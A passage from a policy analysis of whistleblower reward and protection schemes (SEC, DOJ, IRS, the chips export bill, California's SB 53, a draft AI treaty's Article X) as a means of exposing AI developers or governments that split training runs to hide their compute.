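| Justice Department's corporate pilot | Prosecutors obtain forfeiture for a crime on the programme's list | Up to 30% of the first $100 million |
| Justice Department's October 2026 programme | Prosecutors bring criminal charges for certain frauds | $10,000–30,000 |
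| Internal Revenue Service, larger cases | The agency collects unpaid tax | 15–30% of the amount collected |
| Treasury's money-laundering and sanctions programme | The Treasury or Justice Department imposes more than $1 million in penalties | 10–30% of the amount collected |

In a qui tam suit, a private person sues on the government's behalf, and the court keeps the case secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 of these suits in the 2025 fiscal year, and the government recovered more than $6.8 billion under the False Claims Act, according to Brown, LLC's *DOJ Reports Record $6.8 Billion in False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026). Most of the money came from health care.

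A split run could lead to such a suit if the developer sells its models to a federal agency. If the developer falsely certified in the contract that it had complied with all state AI laws, and a court found that this cost the agency $4 million, the developer would owe three times the loss, or $12 million, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower would get $1.8 million to $3.6 million of the $12 million. But the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that the false statement must be material to the government's decision to pay. If the agency would have bought the model anyway, the claim probably fails.

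An employee who argued instead that the developer cheated the government out of a fine would seem to face the same problem that defeated a similar claim in *Simoneaux v. DuPont* (2016). A chemical company's employee brought that claim after the company failed to report gas leaks to the federal environmental regulator. A federal appeals court rejected it because a penalty that nobody has imposed yet is not a debt to the government. In any case, SB 53's penalties would go to California, not the federal government.

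The Justice Department's corporate pilot is an even worse fit. It pays from forfeiture, which is money a court takes because it is connected with a crime, and breaking SB 53's transparency rules is not a crime.

The department announced another programme, the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, on 20 October 2026. Legal 500's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For Tips* (2026) describes the rules. The programme covers health-care fraud and fraud on programmes run by eight federal agencies, including the Department of War. A developer that lied to win defence work might conceivably fall within it, if prosecutors brought criminal charges. The award would be at most $30,000, about five weeks' pay for an engineer who earns $300,000 a year. President Trump described the payments as an uncapped "1% commission", but the published rules don't offer a percentage.

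The department can pay once it has unsealed charges, without waiting for a conviction or a fine, and the fraud needn't have caused any loss. An AI programme could copy these terms even if it paid much more.

Tax awards take far longer. The Internal Revenue Service usually waits to pay until the taxpayer has run out of appeals, and its larger awards have tended to take around ten years. A company that splits a run among several subsidiaries might also misstate what they charge each other, and a finance manager could report any tax it avoided that way. The award would be for the unpaid tax, so reporting the same run would earn her nothing if the accounts were correct.

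The Treasury's programme comes closest in spirit, since it covers structuring in banking, but it doesn't extend to the compute version.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

Congress has considered one bounty programme written with AI in mind, in the Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. It would reward people who report violations of American export controls, especially the smuggling of advanced AI chips. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May 2026, as Senator Mark Warner's office announced in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

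The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, would have 120 days to open the programme. It would have to decide within 60 days whether each report was credible and, if so, begin a formal investigation. It would also have to update the whistleblower within 90 days of the report and at least every 90 days after that. The SEC has no comparable deadline for a decision.

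Awards would be 10–30% of the fine the government collects. The version the Senate passed has no minimum fine, although the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Issue Brief* describes a minimum of $1 million. The bill allows the Commerce Secretary to pay an award but doesn't require it, whereas Dodd-Frank requires the SEC to pay one, so an employee who met every condition might still receive nothing.

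The bill would also let whistleblowers who face retaliation sue directly in federal court to get their jobs back and recover double back pay. Foreign citizens could claim awards, which matters because much of the smuggling happens abroad.

The money would come from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. Whenever a whistleblower's information led to a fine, an amount equal to the fine would go into the fund. The whistleblower would get at most 30% of that, so each successful case would bring in more than its award. The rest could pay for investigating other reports and running the programme. Once the bureau had paid all outstanding awards, it could spend the money on general enforcement, and any surplus would go to the Treasury at the end of the year.

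IAPS warns that if the bureau could spend the money on general enforcement, it would have a reason to pursue unjust penalties. IAPS therefore recommends limiting the fund to awards and the programme's core work. It also expects the fund to take a year or two to build up. Until the first fines arrive, the bureau would have to pay the programme's costs from its ordinary budget. The bureau's annual penalties have ranged from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion since 2011, with a median of $29 million.

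The awards could be very large because the bureau can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. IAPS gives the example of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which made more than 2.9 million AI chip dies that Huawei obtained through front companies. If TSMC had to pay a $1 billion fine, someone who reported the violation could have received up to $300 million.

None of this would help someone who reports an ordinary split run. The Act covers exports, re-exports and transfers that break the export rules, and training a model on lawfully bought chips in Texas is none of these. A technician could claim an award for reporting that his employer had shipped restricted chips to a forbidden buyer, but not for reporting that the chips in his building were doing a third of a hidden run, unless the company had also exported something illegally.

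Export law could include a training threshold. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Under the rule, a company that hid such a model's size and sent its weights abroad might have broken export law. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* page lists the House version of the chips bill as having left committee on 22 April 2026. The Senate version was pending in the House on 11 June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). Either bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it by 3 January 2027.

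### A share of a small fine

California could copy the SEC's percentages into SB 53, but the result would be disappointing. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so the maximum award would be

0.3 × $1 million = $300,000

This is a year's salary for the engineer in the earlier example, and less than a sixth of the equity that Kokotajlo put at risk.

A long concealment might involve more than one violation. Suppose the Attorney General proved that a large developer had failed to publish a transparency report, made a false statement about following its framework and sent four deficient summaries of its internal risks. The maximum penalties would total $6 million, and a 30% award would be $1.8 million. That is close to Kokotajlo's figure, but it assumes that the court would treat all six failures as separate violations and impose the maximum penalty for each. SB 53's earlier maximum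 of $10 million would have allowed an award of $3 million for a single violation.

Whether an award is large enough also depends on the odds. Let q be the chance that a report leads to a fine that the government collects, s the whistleblower's share and F the fine. Let r be the chance of retaliation that costs her an amount L. In purely financial terms, she expects to gain if

q × s × F > r × L

Suppose half of all well-documented reports succeed, the share is 30%, and retaliation would cost her $2 million in equity. Let r be 25%, in line with the share of unfair dismissals that Beri and Baker found. The fine would then have to exceed

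(0.25 × $2 million) / (0.5 × 0.3) ≈ $3.3 million

If only 15% of reports succeeded, the award would have to exceed $11.1 million. Both figures are above California's maximum for one violation, and they leave out lost friends, legal bills and the years of waiting. But most whistleblowers also have moral reasons, so an award may not have to cover the whole expected loss.

Awards would be far larger in Europe if the EU paid them, but it has chosen not to. With the €600 million maximum fine in the earlier example, a 10% award would be €60 million and a 30% award would be €180 million. Even 1% would be €6 million. An actual fine would probably be much smaller than the maximum, but it could still fund a generous award.

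California has also considered awards for people who report privacy violations, in Assembly Bill 2021. Even if the bill is now law, it wouldn't cover a hidden run, because a company can understate a model's compute without misusing anybody's personal data.

### What an AI programme could pay for

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker propose a dedicated office for AI whistleblowers. They know of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, a more theoretical one by Wu (2025). Their first recommendation is to pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the sanction. They start from the SEC's 10–30% and suggest a higher share in AI unless the sanctions are large enough to make up for the careers whistleblowers may give up.

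They also recommend sanctions that outweigh what a company expects to gain by breaking the law. For a split run, this would help the whistleblower as much as the regulator. If California set the maximum penalty at twice the cost of the hidden run, as the export rules do with the value of a transaction, the $135 million run in the earlier example could lead to a penalty of

2 × $135 million = $270 million

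and an award of $27 million to $81 million. Few employees have that much to lose. A penalty of just 10% of the run's cost would be $13.5 million, and 30% of it would still be about $4 million.

Beri and Baker point out that the award must be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise a company and one of its employees could arrange a violation together, pay the penalty and split what was left of the award. With a $1 million penalty, California couldn't safely offer Kokotajlo's $2 million as an award. But it could compensate a whistleblower for equity she had actually lost, since neither she nor the company would profit.

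A percentage of the fine also rewards waiting to report. Suppose an engineer writes to the AI Office during the first part of a split run. The Office begins an informal compliance dialogue, and the company files the correct notification. This is close to the ideal outcome, but there is no fine, so the engineer would get nothing. A colleague who waited to report until the model had been on sale for two years might have earned millions.

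The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, but that only partly solves the problem. A better scheme would pay a fixed sum once the regulator had confirmed the run's true total, then a percentage if a fine followed. The Justice Department's October programme already pays before any fine, and accepting its award doesn't rule out a later one from another programme. A fixed payment of $500,000 would be high for that programme but modest by SEC standards.

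California's penalties are too small and too rare to fund these early payments. The SEC has a large reserve, which stood at $318.5 million at the end of September 2025 and had earned $16 million in interest that year, but a new AI programme would have to start with public money. The Treasury has committed $25 million to the Justice Department's October programme, enough for 50 awards of $500,000. Alternatively, a state could charge large developers an annual fee. Five companies paying $2 million each would raise $10 million a year, a small expense for firms that spend more than ten times as much on a single run. Honest developers would presumably object to paying to catch dishonest ones.

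Who may claim an award matters just as much. Beri and Baker suggest that auditors might not need the same awards, because finding violations is already their job. The chips bill excludes some compliance staff for a similar reason, but lets them claim 120 days after they report the problem internally. One part of a split run can take about three months, so the company might finish the next part before a compliance officer who followed this rule could claim an award. The bill makes exceptions if she reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation or is likely to cause significant financial harm. An AI programme could add another exception for runs still in progress.

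People who helped with the concealment are a harder case. The Justice Department's October programme excludes anyone who "meaningfully participated" in the crime, while the SEC usually pays them, but less. The SEC's approach seems better for a split run, because few innocent people would know about the concealment. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had been complicit. A programme that took this approach could still refuse to pay the executive who ordered the split.

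Large awards would also attract mistaken reports. A technician who sees three similar jobs on the same kind of chips might report them in the hope of receiving millions, when the company is training three lawful models. Beri and Baker argue that such reports do little harm as long as the office rejects them. If companies were fined even when they complied, they would have less reason to comply. The office would therefore need competent staff. Critics of the SEC say that it has only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year. An office that dealt only with the largest AI developers would probably receive far fewer tips, but it would need people who can read a training schedule.

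Beri and Baker would also give employees somewhere to get advice before they report. For a split run, an adviser could tell an engineer whether the parts legally count as one model and which authority to contact first. An engineer who emails a manager first might lose Dodd-Frank's protection, and one who waits until a regulator asks questions might lose the award.

They warn against introducing very high penalties and awards all at once, since companies might use the programme as an argument against audits. A legislature could start by covering false statements about compute, which an investigator can check against a company's records, and add other violations later. California would first have to require developers to state a compute total, because SB 53 doesn't.

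## Do protections and rewards deter companies?

A law that protects or pays whistleblowers may lead more people to report violations, help regulators catch more of them, and deter companies from committing them. These effects are separate, and deterrence is the hardest to measure because nobody can count the violations that companies decided against or the ones that stayed hidden.

The totals that agencies publish don't show whether whistleblower programmes deter companies. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports that in the first ten years of the SEC's programme, tips rose to more than 52,000, and the agency collected almost $5 billion in sanctions and paid more than $1.1 billion to 214 people. These figures could be the same if the programme had deterred nobody, and full deterrence would have left the agency almost nothing to report.

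Researchers have found ways around this problem, and their results for accounting fraud are fairly encouraging. But California's penalty for hiding a training run is so small that more reports would do little to deter a company.

### Do more people report?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. The cases came from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They searched the news to identify who first exposed each fraud, finding about 800 articles per case. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

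Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so employees there can often earn a reward through a qui tam suit. Successful qui tam whistleblowers in the sample collected $46.7 million on average.

The 41% is a share of the frauds that came to light, so it doesn't show how likely an employee who knows about a fraud is to report it. The share could also be high because journalists and analysts are worse at finding healthcare fraud. But the difference remained after controls for other industry characteristics, and it is large enough to suggest that money matters.

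Protection without money looked much less effective. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections had changed how often employees exposed fraud. But Congress passed the Act in 2002 and the sample ended in 2004, which left little time for an effect to appear. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

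*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used a cleaner test. Three federal appeals court decisions made suits under the False Claims Act more rewarding in some parts of the United States but not in others. The paper compared the affected courts with the rest before and after each decision, using more than 5,000 suits from 1994 to 2012. The affected courts received 6.9% more suits.

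That is a modest increase, but the people in the study could already claim a share of the money, and the courts only improved their terms. An AI programme would be a bigger change because it would introduce a reward where there is none now.

Employees also seem more willing to report when losing their job would hurt them less financially. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits and found that employees then filed more complaints about workplace safety. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely. Higher unemployment benefits would make little difference to an engineer who earns $300,000 a year, but a fund that replaced lost equity might have a similar effect on reporting.

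Publicity costs even less, and it can increase whistleblowing. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, used a cutoff to decide which violations to announce in a press release. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) uses that cutoff to isolate the effect of the announcements, and finds that tips rose by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry after a release. The effect was stronger when the release mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme or described misconduct that a whistleblower had reported. This supports the recommendation in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* that an AI office should use press releases to make itself known.

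### Do regulators catch more?

More reports are useful only if they contain something investigators can act on. After the appeals-court decisions in the study by Dey and colleagues, the Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit. The share of suits it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3%. The investigations may have taken longer only because the new allegations were harder to check, but the higher settlement rate suggests that the allegations were worth investigating.

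The study of unemployment benefits found something similar, because the additional complaints came with more violations and more penalties.

Whistleblowers may also affect what happens once a case has begun. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that enforcement began sooner and ended in higher penalties when an employee had made an allegation. According to ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017), penalties for firms were $8.7 million without a whistleblower and $30.5 million with one, and prison sentences for executives were 22.5 months without one and 41.9 months with one.

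This is a correlation, and employees may be more willing to report large frauds. Most of the allegations came from complaints to OSHA, and the researchers couldn't see whether the SEC or the Justice Department had used them. Still, an insider's help could matter even more in a split run, where investigators can't tell from invoices alone that the parts belong together.

### Do companies break the law less?

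The best evidence on deterrence comes from *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022). The SEC's rewards applied to all listed companies at almost the same time, so there was no obvious comparison group. But some states already had their own False Claims Acts, under which a whistleblower could claim a reward for exposing accounting fraud at a company in which the state's pension fund held shares. Berger and Lee used these companies as the comparison group because they expected the new federal rewards to make less difference there.

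They couldn't observe undetected fraud either, so they used the F-score, a measure of how much a company's accounts resemble those of known manipulators. After the federal programme began, the estimated probability of fraud at newly exposed companies fell by 12–22% relative to the comparison group. Berger and Lee combine the midpoint with another estimate, that about 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud:

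0.17 × 11.2% ≈ 1.9%

On these figures, rewards prevented fraud at about one large company in fifty. They also found that the older state laws had reduced the probability of fraud by 11.5%, and that the effect was larger where the rewards were larger. In an earlier dissertation, Lee estimated the effect at 7%, so its size is uncertain, though it seems fairly clear that the laws reduced fraud. The F-score is also only a proxy for fraud, since managers who learned to produce less suspicious accounts would improve their scores without becoming more honest.

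Evidence on insider trading also suggests a deterrent effect. *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading* (Raleigh, 2023) compared companies by how much the SEC's programme had changed the likelihood of whistleblowing. At the more affected companies, insiders' profits on share purchases fell, and they sold shares less often before bad news.

In healthcare, the economist Leder-Luis used Medicare claims to study four groups of False Claims Act cases. According to whistleblower.law's *New Economic Study*, he found that the whistleblowers had saved the government about ten times what it received in settlements. That summary comes from a law firm, so it deserves some caution. *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd's survey of research on rewards, also calls the evidence rather encouraging.

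A company may also behave better after an employee has complained. Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* found that such companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively for at least two years after the year of the allegation. According to Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, he studied 317 large listed companies whose employees had complained to OSHA about retaliation between 2003 and 2010. Because these companies had already faced a complaint, the finding is little help in judging whether others would refrain from breaking the law in the first place.

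None of this proves that rewards are necessary. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) studied protection alone. From the 1970s to the 1990s, courts in one American state after another forbade employers to fire workers for doing something that public policy protects, such as claiming compensation for an injury or reporting a safety violation. An earlier version of the paper estimates that the rule reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11–13%, beginning the year after a state adopted it. Employers also complied better with safety regulations. The rule protected injured workers as well as whistleblowers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from whistleblowing.

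Statutes had a weaker and less consistent effect than the court-made rule, which let employees sue for punitive damages that can be very large. Statutes improved safety only where employers faced strong enough penalties for retaliating. This is a bad sign for SB 53's new chapter, which sets no fine for retaliation and leaves it unclear whether employees can claim damages. But California's courts were the first to adopt the court-made rule, in 1959, and it isn't limited to safety staff. It may deter retaliation at AI companies more than the new chapter does.

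### False reports and bypassed managers

The published version of Dey and colleagues' study shows that a larger share of suits settled when rewards rose. That share should have fallen if higher rewards had mostly attracted weak cases. Critics of rewards argue that they attract people with such cases, and in a 2019 version of the study, Dey and colleagues were also worried that only 30% of the suits ended in a settlement.

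Dyck and colleagues also reply that a smaller share of suits was frivolous in healthcare than in other industries. But they counted a shareholder lawsuit as frivolous if a court dismissed it or the company settled it cheaply, which tells us little about the quality of employees' tips.

Companies also worry that employees will go straight to the government for the money, leaving managers no chance to fix the problem. About half of the whistleblowers in the 2019 version had reported internally first, and Dey and colleagues found no drop in that share when rewards rose. In most cases, the whistleblowers said, the company ignored their internal reports. Only 6% described an internal investigation, and 10% said the company tried to cover the matter up.

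These figures leave out every complaint that a company resolved without a lawsuit, so they make internal reporting look worse than it is. Rewards might also have reduced internal reporting among people who never sued, and the study couldn't have detected such an effect. In a split run, an internal report is most useful if it reaches directors who didn't know about the concealment.

### Money and conscience

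Most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample appeared to have a moral motive, which payment might undermine. Someone who would have reported out of duty may not want colleagues to think she did it for the money.

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) tested this in a laboratory. Each pretend firm had three members, and its manager could break the rules to benefit himself and his employees at the expense of six other participants, who played the public. If an employee reported him, the employee bore a cost and the manager automatically paid a penalty. In some versions, the employee also received a reward larger than this cost, and in some, members of the public could send a smiling or frowning face to anyone who reported. The versions also differed in whether the public knew how much harm it had suffered.

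Rewards significantly increased reporting and, according to a 2017 version by Butler and colleagues, didn't substantially weaken the other motives for reporting. The prospect of being judged by the public increased reporting in some conditions and reduced it in others.

A field experiment found that money had the opposite effect. Fiorin (2023), in *Reporting peers' wrongdoing*, asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance, and offered to pay a random half of them for reporting an absence. An earlier version of the paper gives the sample as 2,040 people.

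| What employees believed would happen | Reported an absence, unpaid | Reported an absence, paid |
|---|---|---|
| Absent colleagues might face penalties | 15% | 10% |
| The government would never see the reports | 6% | 12% |

In an experiment by Fiorin, paying people to report doubled reporting when a report could hurt nobody, but cut it by a third when a report could hurt someone. Fiorin concludes that people dislike being paid to harm others. Another experiment, *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, also found that in some contexts a reward led to less reporting than no reward. Beri and Baker cite a review that found conflicting experimental evidence on how rewards affect reporting.

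The findings may conflict because reporting hurt different people. In the Afghan ministry it hurt a colleague of the same rank, while in the laboratory it hurt a manager who had profited at the public's expense. A split run falls somewhere in between, because the company would pay any fine but a colleague, such as the lawyer who drafted the filing, might lose her job. A programme could reduce the moral discomfort of reporting by penalising the company and the executives who gave the orders, while treating junior staff leniently.

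The reward for reporting a split run might also be worth many years' salary. Neither experiment tested a reward that large, and people who would refuse a small payment on principle may accept several million dollars.

### Waiting for a bigger award

If an award is a percentage of the fine, an employee may gain by letting the violation grow before reporting it. Scheetz and Wall found some evidence that awards encourage this delay. They asked office workers and managers how they would respond to frauds above and below the threshold for an SEC award, and those who knew about the programme appeared more inclined to delay reporting. In later interviews, people were confused about whether the size of the fraud or of the sanction determined eligibility, even after reading the rule, so clearer rules might reduce the delay. These were stated intentions, though, and people facing a real fraud might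 act differently.

Competition between employees should discourage waiting, because the award goes to whoever first brings the information. But with only a dozen people aware of the concealment, competition is weak. If each of the other eleven has a 0.2–1% chance of reporting in a given year, the chance that one of them gets there first is

1 − 0.998^11 ≈ 2% to 1 − 0.99^11 ≈ 10%

Even at the higher figure, an employee would gain financially by waiting a year to report if the award would grow by more than about 12%. It might grow that much under a law like SB 53, since each further false or missing document could count as another violation. In Europe, the maximum fine would also rise if the company's turnover grew quickly, but the EU pays no award.

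### When does the threat outweigh the gain?

Suppose a company weighs only costs. It will comply if

d × L > G

Here d is the chance that the regulator catches and penalises it, L is everything it would then lose, and G is what it gains by hiding the run. Dividing by L gives the smallest chance of being caught that would deter it:

d > G / L

There seems to be no public estimate of G. The company saves the cost of tests and filings, and may be able to release the model sooner. A gain of $20 million is a reasonable guess for a company that only wants to save work and a few weeks. For one in a close race with a competitor, $100 million or more is possible.

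L includes the fine and whatever else the company loses when the story comes out, such as customers, government contracts and staff. The table uses a guess of $200 million for these other losses, but the real figure could be close to zero if customers don't care about filings. For Europe, the table uses a company with a turnover of €20 billion, whose maximum fine is €600 million, and treats a euro as a dollar for simplicity.

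| What the company loses if caught | Total loss | Chance needed to deter a $20 million gain | Chance needed to deter a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's maximum for one violation | $1 million | Impossible | Impossible |
| The same fine and other losses | $201 million | 10% | 50% |
| The EU's maximum fine | $600 million | 3% | 17% |
| The same fine and other losses | $800 million | 2.5% | 13% |
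| A twentieth of the EU's maximum | $30 million | 67% | Impossible |
| The same fine and other losses | $230 million | 9% | 43% |

The twelve people aware of the concealment had a 5–21% chance of producing at least one report within two years. If half of those reports led to a penalty, as in the example of a well-documented report, d would be about 2–11%. Regulators might also find the run without a report, which would raise d somewhat.

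California's fine can't deter either company, even if the Attorney General is certain to catch it. At the top of that range, where d is 10.7%, the expected fine is $107,000, so it would deter only a company that gained less than that from hiding the run. In California, only the other losses could deter either company. If those losses are $200 million, they are just enough at the top of the range to deter a company that would gain $20 million. If they are only $50 million, the same gain would tempt the company unless it saw at least a 39% chance of being caught.

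The EU's maximum fine would probably deter the company with the smaller gain, but not the one in a close race. But a first offence is unlikely to bring the maximum. With a fine of $30 million, deterrence in Europe would also depend mostly on the company's fear for its reputation.

Now suppose that better protection and rewards double each person's yearly chance of reporting, from 0.5% to 1%. Over two years, the chance of being caught and penalised rises from 5.7% to 10.7%. The expected fine rises by about

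0.05 × $1 million = $50,000

in California, and by about

0.05 × $600 million = $30 million

in Europe at the maximum. California would need a far larger penalty before extra reports made much difference to the expected fine. A smaller improvement would achieve even less. A 15% rise in reporting, the effect of OSHA's press releases on nearby facilities, would add only about $8,000 to the expected fine in California.

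Protection could still deter companies there by making exposure more likely, if they would lose customers once exposed. SB 53 deters them less in this way than it could, because it doesn't protect employees who talk to journalists, so the public would learn of the run mainly if the Attorney General sued or the company corrected its filings.

The formula also treats the company as a single decision-maker. A manager whose bonus depends on releasing the model by June may hide a run even when hiding it is not worth the risk for the shareholders, who would pay the fine. Fraud laws deal with this partly through prison sentences for executives. SB 53's transparency penalties are civil and fall on the company, so an executive who orders a concealment has less to fear from them than an executive who falsifies the accounts has from fraud laws.

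### How well do the results carry over to AI?

Most of the financial evidence is about people who earn much less than AI engineers. Dey and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers lost up to 8.6% of their income, or $6,500 a year, and could expect an award of about $140,000. The average award in the earlier study was far higher, at $46.7 million, but that study covered only large companies and counted only whistleblowers who won. For an ordinary employee, $140,000 is still about three years' pay, and more than the income they would lose over ten years.

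An engineer on $300,000 would lose $25,800 a year at the same rate, or $258,000 over ten years, and the same award would be less than six months of her pay. She may also lose equity worth far more than her salary. Beri and Baker mention Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. No award that California could pay would matter much to researchers with such offers.

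The estimate of lost income may also be too low. The researchers couldn't see people's salaries, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. Somebody who took a large pay cut but kept the same house would appear to have lost nothing.

Finding another job could be harder too. Among 89 whistleblowers whose careers the researchers could follow, 52% found a job at least as good as their old one, but 35% had changed industry. A hospital's billing manager can take her skills to an insurer, but someone who specialises in training the largest models has only a few possible employers, and they may all have heard that she reported her company.

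The industry's small size might also help, because news of one successful report would reach most of the relevant engineers within a day. The publicity effect that Heese and Leonelli found could therefore be stronger than it was among scattered factories. News that a company had ruined somebody's career for reporting would spread just as fast.

Companies may also respond to the threat of whistleblowers differently for a split run than for accounting fraud. Berger and Lee suggest that managers who fear whistleblowers tighten their internal controls. That makes sense for accounting fraud, which part of a large company can commit without the leadership knowing. But the decision to split a run is usually made near the top, so better controls wouldn't stop it, and the leadership might respond to the threat by telling fewer people.

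Even if the effect were just as large among AI developers, it would be hard to detect. If five developers each had a 10% chance of hiding a run in a given year, and a new programme cut that chance by 17%, the midpoint of Berger and Lee's range, the expected number of hidden runs would fall from 0.5 a year to about 0.4. Berger and Lee could detect a change of that size because they had many listed companies and a way to score each one's published accounts. An AI regulator would have five companies and no comparable score, and after decades it could still not know whether the programme had worked.

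## What if a government is behind the run?

The laws described so far depend on the government wanting to find a hidden run. A state might instead order one, perhaps to train a military model while telling other countries that it is respecting a limit. Or it might know that a favoured company is hiding a run and choose not to investigate. In both cases, an employee who reports the run to the authorities is telling the people responsible, or their colleagues.

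A government could be behind a run even in places with strong whistleblower laws. California's Attorney General may pass a report on to the federal government, and the EU's Whistleblower Directive doesn't override the rules on classified information. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A bounty paid out of fines wouldn't help either, because a government is unlikely to fine itself.

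An American with a security clearance can lawfully report the run through some channels, such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress. These channels could work well if one agency is hiding the run from the rest of the government. They are much less useful if the president and the committees already know and approve. They also don't entitle her to tell another country.

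### Why the report may be a crime

If an employee's own government is hiding the run from other states, those states are the ones that need to know, but telling them may be espionage. In China, passing state secrets abroad can lead to life imprisonment and, in the most serious cases, death.

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even at a private company. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites this "born secret" doctrine as a precedent for controlling dangerous AI research. A government could apply the same doctrine to a hidden training run. An engineer who multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran would then have produced a state secret, and giving the result to a foreign inspector would be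 a crime.

International inspections alone don't solve this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the treaty or its safeguards protects an informant from her own government. No treaty limiting AI training is in force, so the proposals below are for a future one.

### A private meeting with a foreign inspector

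Baker and colleagues give the most detailed plan for hearing from such employees, and they assume that a determined government may try to stop people from talking. Encrypted internet connections don't protect someone whose computer the state has tampered with or whose screen is in view of a camera. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that employees visit a building near their workplace that the inspecting side has physically secured.

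Anyone who visited voluntarily would attract suspicion. Under the plan, the treaty would therefore require the inspected state to send relevant employees at regular intervals. Every visit would last the same time, so its length would not reveal whether an employee had reported a split run.

The plan also tries to help people who don't know that they have seen a violation. It would work roughly as follows:

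1. The inspected state loads its declarations onto an ordinary computer, including the training code and how much computing each project received.
2. The inspectors take a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters them. They use it to check that the state has made the same declarations elsewhere.
3. An employee reads the parts about her own work. Representatives of both sides are in the room, but neither can see her screen or keyboard.
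4. She tells the inspectors whether the declarations match what she knows, within limits that both sides have agreed.

In a split run, an engineer whose project started from a half-trained model could contradict a false declaration without handing over any code. The limits on what inspectors may ask also protect the inspected state from espionage, since employees can tell their government if inspectors ask for trade secrets.

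The state could send impostors in place of the real employees. Baker and colleagues propose checking names against publications and social media, testing whether visitors have the knowledge their jobs require, and comparing the number of people in each role with the usual number. An impostor could also reveal the deception during the visit.

Interviewing every employee may be impractical, and Baker and colleagues consider it especially so at a chipmaker or cloud company with around 100,000 employees. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff in total. Interviewing each of them for an hour four times a year would take 20,000 hours, or about a dozen full-time interviewers. Cost is therefore not much of an obstacle if inspectors concentrate on AI developers, although they would miss many of the technicians and suppliers.

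The more serious limit is that a state might use only a small, loyal group and watch it closely. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes and interviews as "unclear", and don't know whether rewards, asylum or a culture that favours reporting would overcome a major effort to keep staff loyal. Regular visits also need the state's cooperation. If it refuses, inspectors lose their best source of information, though they can treat the refusal as a sign that something is wrong.

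### What Article X promises

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

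Article X protects people who, in good faith, give the treaty's members credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. Its text covers prohibited training, undeclared data centres, false declarations and attempts to evade inspection. The commentary adds training by "prohibited distributed training methods". Another article restricts research into methods designed to avoid the thresholds or to train superintelligence outside monitored sites. An insider could therefore report a split run at the planning stage, a case that neither of California's statutes clearly covers.

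Article X protects employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials. Relatives and close associates have the same protection if they helped with the report or are in danger because of it. Governments may not imprison them, prosecute them, cancel their visas or restrict their movement. Confidentiality agreements cannot prevent a report, and people may report anonymously. Member states must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, give them travel documents and arrange safe transit.

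This is much broader than any law now in force, but it is weaker when the accused government is the United States or China. The treaty also requires its technical body to give both countries all the compliance-relevant information it receives, unfiltered. Article X tells the body to protect informants' identities, but even if the body removed an informant's name, a detailed account of three linked projects might identify one of the dozen people who know about the concealment.

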